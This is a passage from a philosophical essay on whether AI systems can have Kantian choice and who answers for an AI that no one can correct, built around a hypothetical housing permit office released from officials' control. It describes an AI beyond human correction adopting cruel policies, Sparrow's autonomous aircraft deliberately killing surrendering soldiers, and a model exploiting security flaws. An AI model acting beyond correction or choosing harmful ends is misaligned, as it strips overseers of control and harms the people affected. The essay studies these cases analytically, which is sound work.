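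So determinism cannot distinguish people from computers. Manna and Nath (2021) argue in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Kantian free will and choice have no place in a deterministic model of agency. But the eclipse comparison describes a deterministic model of human behaviour, and Kant accepts it. If a computer is unfree on his theory, that must be because no free being underlies what we observe. An engineer could not establish this by examining the circuits, just as a surgeon could not find a free being by examining a brain.

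Kant's other machine comes up a few pages later (5:101), where he discusses whether people can be free if God created them. If God made people and everything about them, God seems to be the cause of whatever they do. Kant says that if people's actions in time were all there was to them, a man would be an automaton like those built by Jacques de Vaucanson, an eighteenth-century French inventor whose mechanical figures included a flute player. Self-consciousness would make the man a thinking automaton, but he would be deluded in thinking himself free, because the ultimate cause of his movements would lie "in a foreign hand".

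Kant escapes this conclusion by saying that God creates people as they are in themselves, not their behaviour in time. Being created then "cannot make the slightest difference" to their freedom. So on Kant's theory, having a maker does not turn a being into an automaton. Programmers differ from God because they work entirely in time, on the mechanism that produces the behaviour. But parents and teachers also work on children in time. Some children turn out so badly, despite an education that did others good, that people think of them as born villains, yet Kant holds that they are as responsible as anybody else.

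On the transcendental standard, the question is whether anyone has reason to regard the permit office the way people regard one another. In a passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* that Schönecker quotes (A346–347/B404–405), Kant says that nobody can learn what a thinking being is from outer experience, and that we can represent something else as a thinking being only by transferring our own consciousness to it. People readily do this with each other. With an AI, the evidence that would normally prompt the transfer is suspect, because a system that has learned from millions of pages of human writing will produce convincing sentences about duty and remorse whether or not anything in it corresponds to them. The nurse can reasonably decline to make the transfer, though she could not prove that making it would be a mistake.

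### Understanding that one is bound

If people know their freedom only through the moral imperative, it makes sense to ask whether a machine could recognise that it ought to do something. Schönecker thinks the argument from transcendental freedom already shows that a computer cannot have practical reason, by which he means the power to know and to will the good. But he prefers to argue from feeling, because readers often overlook how much it matters in Kant's ethics.

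In Schönecker's reading of Kant, people use reason to work out what the moral law requires, by testing whether everyone could act on their maxim. But people also have inclinations that conflict with the law, so for them it is a command, and they know through a feeling of respect that it binds them. Without that feeling, someone might work out what the law requires and not know that he was obligated to do it. Schönecker holds that computers have no feelings, and that they therefore cannot understand the moral law as a command and have no practical reason.

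He allows that a machine might run the test. The permit office could check whether everyone could follow the rule "give the best flat to whoever complains loudest", and reject it. It would then act in accordance with duty, like a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to keep his customers, but it could not act from duty, which the shopkeeper could choose to do.

Schönecker uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson to argue that computers do not feel. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, which she did not know from the physical facts. Schönecker says that we can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

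Mary's case doesn't support this conclusion and seems, if anything, to count against it. If complete physical knowledge leaves out what an experience is like, someone could know everything about the nurse's brain without finding her feelings there. So an engineer who knows everything about the permit office and finds no feelings hasn't shown that it has none. Schönecker himself lists a problem for his argument: human minds presumably developed out of unconscious matter, and nobody has a convincing account of how.

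Schönecker also has to account for holy beings, whose wills always agree with the moral law. They have nothing to overcome, so the law does not command them and they need no feeling of respect, yet Kant does not regard them as machines. Schönecker replies that a holy being still wills something, whereas a computer's states are not about anything. This reply no longer depends on feeling, so if a computer's states could be about something, such as a family or a vacant flat, he would need another reason to rank the computer below the holy being.

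In the same collection, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker reach his conclusion by a different argument. A self-driving car may have one rule that protects human life and another that makes the ride comfortable, and the two can conflict. If robots were moral agents, they would therefore resemble human rather than holy beings. A human will can act on its representation of a law, which is more than behaving as the law requires. Benossi and Bernecker find it implausible that robots do this. They think robots follow their rules blindly.

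That is hard to say of the permit office, which can find a clause in the housing statute, detect a conflict with another clause and report which of the two it applied. But representing a rule is different from accepting that it binds you, as the devil's case showed. Benossi and Bernecker's second condition, autonomy, concerns this difference. They follow Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek, who hold that autonomous beings make the moral law binding on themselves but do not invent it. According to Benossi and Bernecker, a robot cannot bind itself in this way, even if it learned its rules from experience rather than from a programmer. In either case the rules would come from an "alien hand", another translation of the phrase Kant uses about Vaucanson's automaton.

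### A sense of justice without feelings

Other philosophers think a being could recognise what it owes to people without feeling anything. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls, whose theory of justice owes a great deal to Kant. Rawls holds that anyone with two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, counts as a full and equal member of society in questions of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person with valid claims of its own.

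Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use Rawls because he wanted citizens to be able to agree on who counts as a person while disagreeing about the mind or the soul. People may never agree on whether a machine can feel. If personhood depended on that, some citizens would be imposing a philosophical doctrine on others who could reasonably reject it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think sentience is the wrong test for personhood. Treating human beings merely as creatures that suffer and enjoy things leaves out their ability to reason morally and to pursue a life of their own choosing, which gives them their special standing.

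Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are nevertheless sceptical about current language model agents, which combine a large language model with software that lets it plan, remember and use tools. They do not believe that these agents have either moral power, or that the powers will emerge by themselves in later models. Designers would probably have to build them in deliberately. A person also has to persist, because Rawls attributes the powers to someone who exercises them over a complete life. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes could conceivably feel something, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. The permit office, which has run the town's housing for decades, could more easily meet this condition. It would not need extraordinary intelligence to be a person either, since ordinary people are persons.

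A sense of justice comes close to what the law standard demands, though Rawls and Kant use personhood for different purposes. Rawls's conception of the person settles whom citizens should treat as fellow members, and it deliberately takes no position on the underlying nature of those members. If right depends on morality, as Guyer argues, an agreement among citizens to treat the permit office as a member could not by itself put the office under a duty. Someone who thinks that right has a basis independent of morality can accept Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument more readily, because it requires of a machine only what is required of people in public life.

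Schönecker's argument from feeling also matters less on the independent view, because a machine that could never act from duty might still understand public law well enough to be held responsible for breaking it. But if duties of right are moral duties, a being must be able to grasp that it is bound in order to have them. The disagreement about whether a machine could meet the law standard is therefore partly the old disagreement about how right relates to morality, which better machines will not settle.

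### List's three conditions

The ends standard is the least demanding of the three, and the strongest case for AI choice falls under it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that an AI system could have free will in the sense that matters in ordinary life. He takes his approach from Daniel Dennett, not Kant. A judge who asks whether a defendant acted freely wants to distinguish someone who planned a crime from a sleepwalker who knocked over a lamp. She does not ask whether the defendant could have broken the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed his character. List thinks three conditions capture the difference between the planner and the sleepwalker.

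The first is intentional agency, the ability to pursue goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of how they should be or a ranking of possible outcomes. To find out whether a system has beliefs and desires, he recommends asking whether we can explain its behaviour well without them. Dennett tends to treat the success of explanations that use beliefs and desires as all there is to agency, whereas List treats it as evidence for something real, just as the success of explanations involving gravity is evidence that gravity exists. A resident could predict where the permit office would put the next family much better by assuming that it was trying to house hospital staff near the hospital than by studying its circuits.

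This is also a reply to Schönecker's claim that a computer's states are not about anything. If nobody can explain the office's decisions without mentioning what it represents, we have the same kind of reason to believe in its representations as in other people's. This reason isn't conclusive, since a useful way of talking can still be false. But Schönecker would have to explain why the reasoning is good enough for people and not for machines.

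List's second condition is that the agent has alternative possibilities. If the office runs on deterministic software, its exact internal state allows only one decision about the nurse, so it is not obvious how it could have an alternative. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The office can only refuse her if we describe every detail of its circuits, but if we describe only its beliefs and aims, it may be able either to refuse her or to grant the permit. He says the same of people, whose brains might be just as deterministic.

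Kant would regard List's freedom as another case of the turnspit's. Leaving past details out of a description does not put them in the agent's power. Kant had more respect for Joseph Priestley, who openly denied freedom, than for writers who treated the will as a mechanism but preserved its freedom "in words only". List would presumably answer that no judge has ever required more freedom than this. Their disagreement is over the transcendental standard, however, and List's freedom could satisfy the ends standard even if Kant's description of it is correct.

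The third condition is causal control: the agent's beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. List's example is a committee member who raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. He would have kept his arm down without that intention, and would still have raised it in similar circumstances if he had the intention. The permit office seems able to meet this condition. If it had ranked the nurse above the family that got the flat, it would have issued her the permit, even if it had been running on a different computer.

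List does not attribute free will to everything that can be described in this way. A thermostat "believes" that a room is cold and "wants" it warmer, but we can explain its behavior just as well by treating it as a simple mechanism. He says the same of an ordinary chess computer, and he attributes free will only where treating a system as a chooser explains it clearly better than treating it as a mechanism. He is less worried that many AI systems wait for a prompt. They may have free will only while they are working, as a hibernating animal is an agent only for part of the year. A military drone that watched a coast for months and dealt with threats nobody had foreseen would be active for long periods.

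These conditions overlap a good deal with Kant's definition of choice (6:213). A system that has alternatives and acts on its own ranking of them can, in a thin sense, do or refrain as it pleases. But Kant also requires an awareness that one's action can bring about its object. This could mean only that the system represents what is within its power, as the permit office does if it issues permits for vacant flats and doesn't try to assign people to unbuilt ones. It could also mean that the system consciously experiences its power. On this second reading, Kantian choice would require consciousness, though List thinks free will doesn't, and the dispute about whether machines feel anything would return even under the ends standard.

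Kant's contrast between choice and wish favours the thinner reading, because it depends on whether a person believes he can bring about the object, and how that belief feels makes no obvious difference. But Kant had only conscious beings in mind, so he had no reason to say which reading he meant.

Even if the office satisfies all of List's conditions, it may have only the kind of choice an animal has. List thinks great apes probably have free will as he defines it, but he does not think this makes them morally responsible, because responsibility also requires moral understanding. His argument can therefore show that a machine meets the loose version of the ends standard, which a wolf might also meet. To meet the strict version, the machine would need free choice, which a wolf lacks.

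### What present systems do

List mainly wants to establish how one would find out whether an AI system has free will, and he does not claim to show that any current system does. He treats what goes on inside these systems as a partly empirical question, and some of the evidence he reports concerns belief. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied how language models handle data about places, historical figures and news headlines. They found that the models had learned representations of space and time that held up across different prompts and covered different kinds of things, such as cities and landmarks. Individual artificial neurons also reliably encoded positions in space or time. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded cautiously that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

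This supports half of the first condition. An agent needs some representation of the world to act on, but it can have one without having an aim. The permit office might represent how far every flat is from the hospital without being disposed to put nurses near the hospital.

However, a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, or to the same question in different words. Critics infer that its output reflects statistical patterns in text rather than stable beliefs. Emily Bender and her colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply, in work that List discusses, that a system trained to predict text well might develop something like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. They think that whether a given system has them is largely an empirical question.

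Consistency matters at least as much for aims. A researcher could give the permit office the same two households twice, changing only the order or wording of their applications. If its preference changed each time, it would be hard to say that it preferred either household. If it ranked the nurse above a teacher, the teacher above a student and the student above the nurse, it would be equally hard to identify one aim behind its decisions. Some inconsistency would not rule out an aim, since people also answer differently when someone rewords a question. Very consistent rankings would be good evidence under the ends standard, but no evidence of whether the office recognised any obligation, because a completely ruthless office could be consistent too.

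The evidence that systems can choose means is stronger. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite tests of Mythos Preview, a model by the AI company Anthropic. The model found serious security flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. In almost every case, the human testers only gave it an initial prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The evidence comes from Anthropic itself and concerns one kind of work, but a system could hardly do such work without choosing intermediate goals and changing its plans when an attempt failed.

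The final goal, however, came from the prompt. In Ripstein's account, a purposive being chooses the ends for which it will use its means, and carrying out someone else's request, even over a long and difficult task, shows much less about whether a system does that. The same is true of an employee whose manager tells her to look for security flaws. We think she has ends of her own because she could refuse, look for another job, or stop halfway on finding something she didn't want to help the company exploit. Comparable evidence about an AI would have to come from cases where its instructions don't cover the situation or conflict with something else it pursues. When Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call present systems autonomous, they mean only that the systems select actions, adjust their plans and pursue goals without continuous guidance.

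### Whose ends they are

Even if a system handled such cases impressively, one could object that its ends are not its own. Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, applies Kant's remark about Vaucanson's automaton to AI. In her view, the machine's "will" is the will of the person who developed it, and its goals serve human desires. She treats unexpected behavior as an error for people to correct, not as evidence of a will. She concludes that AI carries a "quasi-human will" and can conform to the laws of a state, as a person can, but cannot act morally.

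Her objection is partly about where the ends came from, but outside influences shape human ends too. The nurse may have gone into nursing because her mother was a nurse and took her to the ward on Saturdays, yet nobody concludes from this that nursing is her mother's end rather than her own. List points out that nobody could have free will if it required control over everything that had shaped one's preferences. Kant cannot consistently make the objection in this form either, given what he says about badly behaved children.

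A machine's ends are unusual, however, because somebody designed them for his own purposes. Some Kantians credit animals with a modest "preference autonomy" because animals have preferences and act on them. Benossi and Bernecker argue that robots lack it because any desires a robot displayed would result, directly or indirectly, from human programming, while nobody programmed an animal's impulses. But evolution shaped a wolf's appetite at least as thoroughly as any engineer shapes a machine, and it is not clear why preferences produced by a blind process should count as the wolf's own if preferences produced by deliberate design would not count as the machine's.

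The deliberate process has another will behind it, whose purposes the machine serves. That is a good reason to look for the people behind a machine, as the tool view does, but it doesn't show that the machine has no choice. Parents sometimes bring up a daughter to take over the family shop so that she will support them in old age. If she comes to love the work and keeps the shop going after they die, she has made it her end, which on Kant's view only she could do, whatever her parents intended.

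Fedotova's remark about correcting errors concerns who controls an AI's ends, not where they came from. While officials can retrain the permit office whenever it departs from their wishes, it keeps its ends only as long as they allow. Nobody can correct the released office. But if an AI's ends became its own as soon as nobody could change them, the officials would have given the office a will on the day they lost control of it, without altering anything inside it. It seems more plausible that their control affected whose purposes the office served, not whether it had a will. Similarly, a slave is still capable of choice even if his master can punish him for every independent act.

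List compares AI with companies, which he thinks can also satisfy his three conditions. Kendy Hess, whom he quotes, argues that companies act from their own mechanisms for responding to reasons, though they may at first seem "effectively puppets" moved by outside forces. Her argument helps to show that something people have assembled for their own purposes can have reasons of its own. It helps less with the law standard, because companies meet that standard through their members and the orphaned office has no members.

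The hardest version of the objection to answer doesn't depend on the machine's history. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, says that an AI agent may have various incentives but cannot freely choose which of them to make its reason for acting. It will always follow whichever best satisfies its performance measures, as its programming dictates. A nurse, by contrast, may be exhausted and badly want to snap at a patient, but keep her temper because he deserves better. She has the incentive to snap but doesn't make it her reason for acting. An AI could be programmed to treat the patient well, but Wright denies that anyone could program it to choose to do so because it is right.

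This is close to Kant's distinction between human and animal choice, and it would keep AI on the animal side. But it may assume too much about how trained systems work. A teacher who gives a child sweets for reading may end up with an adult who reads for pleasure and has forgotten the sweets. Similarly, a finished system need not pursue the measure that engineers used to train it. Training a system to predict text, for example, might produce internal states whose role is to represent the world. Whether a system can have an aim and set it aside for a reason is therefore an open question, and hard to test. If residents convinced the permit office that one of its criteria was unjust, and it dropped the criterion although this made its other targets harder to reach, that would look like choosing its reasons. A critic could still say that its training had made it responsive to such arguments.

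That reply is weaker than it seems, because people also learn to respond to moral arguments. Kant says that virtue "can and must be taught" (6:477), as Benossi and Bernecker note in discussing children, so he can hardly hold that a capacity is worthless because somebody instilled it. But a teacher who tells a boy he ought to return another child's pencil assumes he can come to see the demand as addressed to him, whereas a farmer who trains a guard dog to leave the chickens alone only needs to change what it does. The permit office's makers trained it to respect other people's homes. Someone who thinks it has choice in Kant's full sense has to hold that this training was more like teaching the boy than training the dog.

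## Whether responsibility traces back when no one can steer the AI

While officials control the permit system, the nurse can complain to them if it refuses her a flat. Once they have given up control of it, they can truthfully tell her that they didn't make this decision, didn't expect it and can't change it. The system may be unable to answer for the refusal either, since it is doubtful that anyone can attribute a duty to it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a machine has done something a person would have to answer for, but it seems unfair to make anyone answer for it.

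### Machines that keep learning

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the way people usually divide responsibility for machines. If a candle burns down a house while its owner is using it as intended, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. In both cases, whoever had control is responsible. For Matthias, control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives based on them.

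Sometimes nobody has control over a machine. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute delay on the radio signals, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible for the loss, and society bears it. That is acceptable for the occasional accident, but he thinks learning machines will make such cases common. Suppose instead that the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience which kinds of ground are hard to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator did not send it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on what it had learned on Mars. In another of his examples, an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting.

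Matthias describes how the makers of such machines give up control in stages. A programmer who writes every instruction can find an error and correct it. The knowledge in a neural network is spread across many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people have to infer it from tests. A system that learns by trial and error while in use keeps changing, so even the test results go out of date. It also can't explore without making mistakes, so its maker has to permit some.

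His argument has three steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for those things.

Matthias doesn't think society can realistically give up these machines, so he concludes that it must find a way to deal with the gap in its morality and laws. The released permit office, which keeps revising its own methods, seems to be a clear case of this gap.

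But Matthias's second step concerns particular events, such as the executive's wait for the lift. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type without properly advertising the dangers, which he calls "a different point". That is the main point for the released office, because the officials had complete control over whether to release the system, even though they could not control what it would do afterwards. Matthias also says that statistics about how well lifts perform are no guarantee against errors. This is true of any particular lift on a particular day, but a manufacturer who knows how often her lifts go wrong knows what risk she is imposing on passengers, even if she can't tell which of them will be late.

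### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Robert Sparrow, who later argued that a friendly AI would be our master, gave the best-known version of the problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target, and perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

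The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks holding them responsible would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a more natural person to hold responsible. Armies already blame officers when artillery shells land in the wrong place, because whoever orders the firing accepts that risk. Sparrow agrees that this may work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but he thinks it becomes unfair to blame the commander if the aircraft really chooses its own targets.

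The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow assumes that a being can be morally responsible only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering that matters to us. For the machine's suffering to matter in this way, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine if we punished it and then discovered that a different aircraft had dropped the bomb. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition.

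Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to answer for what they do. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone be answerable for the deaths in it. He thinks combatants owe their enemies at least this much, since the enemies' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were.

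Critics reject different parts of this argument. Schieman treats the weapon as a tool and says that people who let lethal robots loose will, in an obvious sense, be responsible for what the robots do. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, considers whether there might be reasons to punish the machine.

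Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also weakens his argument. Most people would hold a commander who gives a rifle to a ten-year-old more responsible for the deaths that follow, because the child can't answer for them. The parents of a grown-up criminal, by contrast, were entitled to let their son leave home, and he can answer for himself. So it matters whether the officials who released the permit office were entitled to do so, like the parents, or not, like the commander.

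Sparrow also claims that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That isn't true of people. A hired killer decides for himself to pull the trigger, but the man who paid him is still responsible for the death.

Someone who believes in a responsibility gap can accept both of these points. The man who hires a killer wants a particular person dead, whereas the commander may have wanted the surrendering soldiers to live. He took a risk by using the aircraft, and it deliberately killed them. Another commander might take the same risk with an identical aircraft and have nothing go wrong. Both would be answerable for taking the risk, but it is harder to see why only the first should be answerable for a massacre.

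Linda Eggert's *Autonomised harming* (2023) describes a related difficulty. Moral principles about when it is permissible to harm someone rely on rights and duties, which artificial agents lack. If the aircraft has no duties, it breaches none when it drops the bomb. The commander does have duties, but he did not decide to bomb these soldiers. It can then look as though the prisoners were killed without anyone breaching the duty not to kill them.

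### Kant's rule about results

Kant would not start by asking who controlled the result. In the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:227–228), he first compares what a person did with what the law required. She may have done more than it required, which is meritorious, exactly what it required, which is merely what she owed, or less, which is a wrong. He then gives a rule for imputing results:

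- The results of an action that she owed, good or bad, cannot be imputed to her.
- The results of failing to do something meritorious cannot be imputed to her either.
- The good results of a meritorious action can be imputed to her.
- The bad results of a wrongful action can be imputed to her.

Foresight is not part of the rule. If a woman returns a borrowed axe on the agreed day and its owner then cuts his foot with it, the injury is not imputed to her. If she had stolen the axe and accidentally cut a stranger's foot with it, the injury could be imputed to her even if she had been careful.

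Kant applies the same thought to a murderer at the door in his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. The murderer asks a householder whether his friend, the intended victim, is inside. Benjamin Constant had argued that the householder may lie, because people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. Kant disagrees. Suppose the householder says his friend has gone out, believing him to be inside, but the friend has slipped out unnoticed, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant says the householder may justly be accused of causing the death (8:427), because if he had told the truth as he knew it, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. Kant holds that a liar must answer for the consequences, even in a civil court, "however unforeseen they may have been".

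Kant reaches the opposite verdict if the householder tells the truth and the murderer finds the friend inside. The truth harmed the friend, but the householder did not wrong him. Kant calls the harm an accident because the householder wasn't free to choose what to say. If he had to speak at all, he had to tell the truth.

Control still matters on this account, but only control over the action, not over everything that follows from it. Matthias's programmer says he could not have predicted what the vehicle would do. Kant would ask whether he was entitled to send it out. If he was not, his inability to predict its behaviour does not excuse him, though he needs no excuse if he had a duty to send it out.

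Combining this rule with Sparrow's argument leads in a circle. Sparrow says that deploying the aircraft is wrong because nobody can answer for its killings. But if deploying it is wrong, Kant's rule imputes the killings to the commander. He then answers for them, which removes Sparrow's reason for calling the deployment wrong. If there was no other reason, the commander did no wrong, the rule no longer imputes the killings to him, and nobody can answer for them again.

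There are two ways out of this circle. One is to show that the deployment was wrong for some other reason, for example because the commander had not tested the aircraft. The other is to separate Sparrow's two requirements: the soldiers' relatives want someone who must answer for the deaths, and they want that person's reasons for killing these men. Kant's rule may give them someone who must answer, but it cannot give them the reasons, because the commander had no reason for killing the men and may not know why the aircraft did.

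### If the release was wrong, and if it was not

The officials in the nurse's town would therefore be responsible for the results of releasing the permit office if they had no right to release it, and there is a good case that they had none. They held the power to allot housing on behalf of the town, and the town could correct them if they used it badly. A trustee may choose how to invest a family's money, but he may not lock it in a vault and destroy the combination, even if he believes it will be safest there. The officials similarly made it impossible for themselves or their successors to correct how the town's housing is allotted.

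If that was wrong, the officials are responsible for its bad results, even the surprising ones. Suppose that after ten years of revising its methods, the office begins to separate elderly couples because it has found that this frees more bedrooms. None of the officials imagined such a rule, and all of them are horrified by it, but on Kant's principle they are still responsible for the separations.

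Responsibility for the nurse's own refusal is less straightforward. The controlled office would have refused her too, for the same reasons, so the release may not be why she lost the flat. But it took away her chance to have someone reconsider the refusal. The officials might have overturned it, as the neighbours might have caught Kant's murderer. The officials are answerable for leaving her with nobody to ask. Whether they are also answerable for the lost flat depends on what they would have done if she had asked them.

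Suppose instead that nobody did anything wrong. The officials kept the controls in a well-protected building, an earthquake destroyed it, and the office kept running elsewhere. Under Kant's rule, the nurse then has nobody to hold answerable, unless people could regain control and fail to try. This would not trouble Kant, because he thinks some harms are accidents. There is still a gap in responsibility, but it is no more mysterious than when an earthquake destroys a house.

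Most people who release an AI system fall between these cases, because they have neither a duty to release it nor a duty not to. They are merely permitted to, like someone who opens a shop. Kant says that the results of owed actions are not imputed and that the bad results of wrongful ones are, but his rule doesn't clearly cover the bad results of actions that are merely permitted. His reason for excusing the truthful householder doesn't extend to them, since the householder had no choice about telling the truth, while a company that sells an AI system to run a permit office could have sold something else. A Kantian could therefore hold, without contradicting the rule, that people who take risks for their own purposes, without being obliged to, should bear some of the losses when things go badly, although Kant doesn't say this himself.

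### Whether the rule is too harsh

Jens Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, writes that Kant's essay on the murderer at the door has scared more students off his moral theory than any of his other works, and that interpreters call it "grotesque" and "shocking". They object mainly to the claim that the householder may not lie to save his friend. One can reject that claim and still accept that wrongdoers must answer for unforeseen results. If the lie was permissible, the householder did nothing wrong, so the principle doesn't apply to him.

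A more ordinary wrong is a fairer test. A man borrows a ladder and keeps it a day longer than he agreed. On the extra day, lightning destroys the ladder in his yard. He could not have foreseen this, yet it seems right that he should pay for a new one, because the ladder would not have been there if he had returned it on time. Now suppose there is no lightning, but the ladder's owner, unable to clean his gutters that day, goes for a walk and a car kills him. If a wrongdoer is responsible for every bad result of his wrong, the borrower is responsible for this death too, which is absurd.

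The lightning and the car were equally unforeseeable, so foresight cannot explain the difference between them. A better explanation is that the borrower had no right to expose the ladder to the hazards of his own yard, and the lightning was one of them. The agreement about the ladder was not meant to keep its owner off the roads. A Kantian could therefore limit the rule to results that come from what made the act wrongful. The rule would still cover the householder's lie in Kant's story, because he used a falsehood to direct where the murderer went, and that is how the murderer met the friend.

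Under this limit, the officials are responsible for the separated couples. Releasing the office was wrong because nobody could correct its decisions afterwards, and a cruel policy that nobody can correct is a result of that. But if a visitor slipped and broke his wrist on the steps of the building where the officials signed the release, the wrongness of the release would not make them responsible for his injury.

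Given this limit, the rule is also less harsh on people who release autonomous systems than it first appears. The officials didn't foresee that the office would separate couples, but they knew it would revise its methods in ways they couldn't predict. People usually want such a system for that reason, and someone who releases one to find solutions nobody has thought of has little ground to object to being held responsible for a solution it finds.

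Someone can also be answerable for a result without being fully to blame for it. Kant says that how far a deed can be imputed to someone depends on the obstacles they had to overcome, so a wrong committed in agitation counts for less than the same wrong committed after cool deliberation (6:228). Officials who released the office in a panic, to keep it from an approaching army, might owe the separated couples a great deal of help but deserve very little punishment. The borrower likewise owes his neighbour a new ladder, but nobody would think him wicked.

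### What the law asks of developers and users

California has rejected one form of the responsibility gap. A 2025 bill, AB 316, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have harmed someone from claiming in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, existing law already made people responsible for injuries they cause by wilful acts or by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property.

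The California Assembly approved the final version of AB 316 by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presented it as a simple guardrail that would hold up as the technology changed. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The firm says the law's logic is that if computers make decisions but cannot be accountable for them, accountability shifts to the people who built, modified or deployed them.

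The law is weaker than that description suggests. The section removes one defence and does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the comparative fault of others. If the nurse sued the officials, and we leave aside any special rules about suing a public body, they could not defend themselves by saying that the office had acted on its own, but they could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The California rule is therefore more lenient than Kant's, which does not allow the liar that defence.

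Californian law, however, rejects Sparrow's inference that the more a machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to hold its makers responsible. The machine's independence is no longer a defence by itself. If the officials could have foreseen that an unsupervised office would eventually treat people cruelly, they can't escape liability by arguing that it decided to do so independently.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software, even if they were not at fault. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after its release. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A manufacturer can generally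 escape liability by showing that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence.

Unlike Kant's rule, product liability does not depend on a wrongful act. A company may have been entitled to sell its software and still have to pay when a defect injures someone. Product liability can therefore cover some harms that follow a rightful release. It would not help the nurse, because the directive covers harms such as death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not a long bus journey. Compensation would also show only that lawmakers had decided who should bear the cost, not that the manufacturer had wronged anyone.

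### Making oneself unable to help

Some officials might use the gap to avoid blame. In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe what they call agency laundering. A person launders his agency when he has a technology or procedure act for him and lets this obscure his responsibility, so that people who suffer the results do not ask him to answer for them. An official in the controlled office does this if he tells the nurse that the computer has decided, when he could easily overturn its decision.

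An official could avoid blame more thoroughly by releasing the office. Suppose a housing official wants to keep poor families away from the seafront but does not want to defend this in public. He chooses criteria that will have that effect, puts the system beyond anyone's control, and tells each family that asks for help that he is sorry. Unlike the official who shrugs, he is telling the truth when he says he can do nothing. But he made himself unable to help so that he would have this excuse. Under Kant's rule, he is clearly answerable for the results, because the release was wrongful.

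Eggert raises the "peculiar possibility" that delegating harmful acts to AI could make some ordinarily impermissible acts permissible. This is more troubling than a loss of responsibility alone, because delegation might remove the wrong as well. For example, no official may refuse a family a home because he dislikes their surname. But if an AI runs the permit office and has no duties, it breaches none by refusing them for the same reason. An official who could arrange the refusal this way could harm the family without anyone wronging them.

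A Kantian can answer that the official's duty still applies when he delegates, just as a man who brings a hillside down on a road is responsible for blocking it. An official who sets up a machine in order to refuse certain families has refused them himself. This answer is weaker when he has no such purpose and merely fails to ask what the office will do with surnames. Being careless about whether families suffer discrimination is wrong, but it is a different wrong from discriminating against them.

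Eggert also gives weight to rectificatory justice, which requires people to put right what they have done. The officials can't change the office's decision, but they could pay for the nurse's taxis or help to build homes that the office doesn't control. They may owe her this help even though they have lost all power over her application.

### Having made a ruler and being one

So far, the argument has been about who answers for the released office, which is a separate question from who rules through it. Even if the officials must answer for having put the town under the office, it does not follow that their choice now decides where the nurse lives, or that she is still subject to that choice.

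People who create a system of rule usually also rule through it, because they tend to stay in charge of it. But either can happen without the other. Officials who inherit control of an office from their predecessors rule through it, even though they did not create it and may have voted against it. Officials who gave up control of the office created it but no longer rule through it. Suppose they regret releasing it, read the nurse's application and unanimously want her to have the flat near the hospital. She still does not get it. If she were subject to their choice, a change in that choice would make some difference to her.

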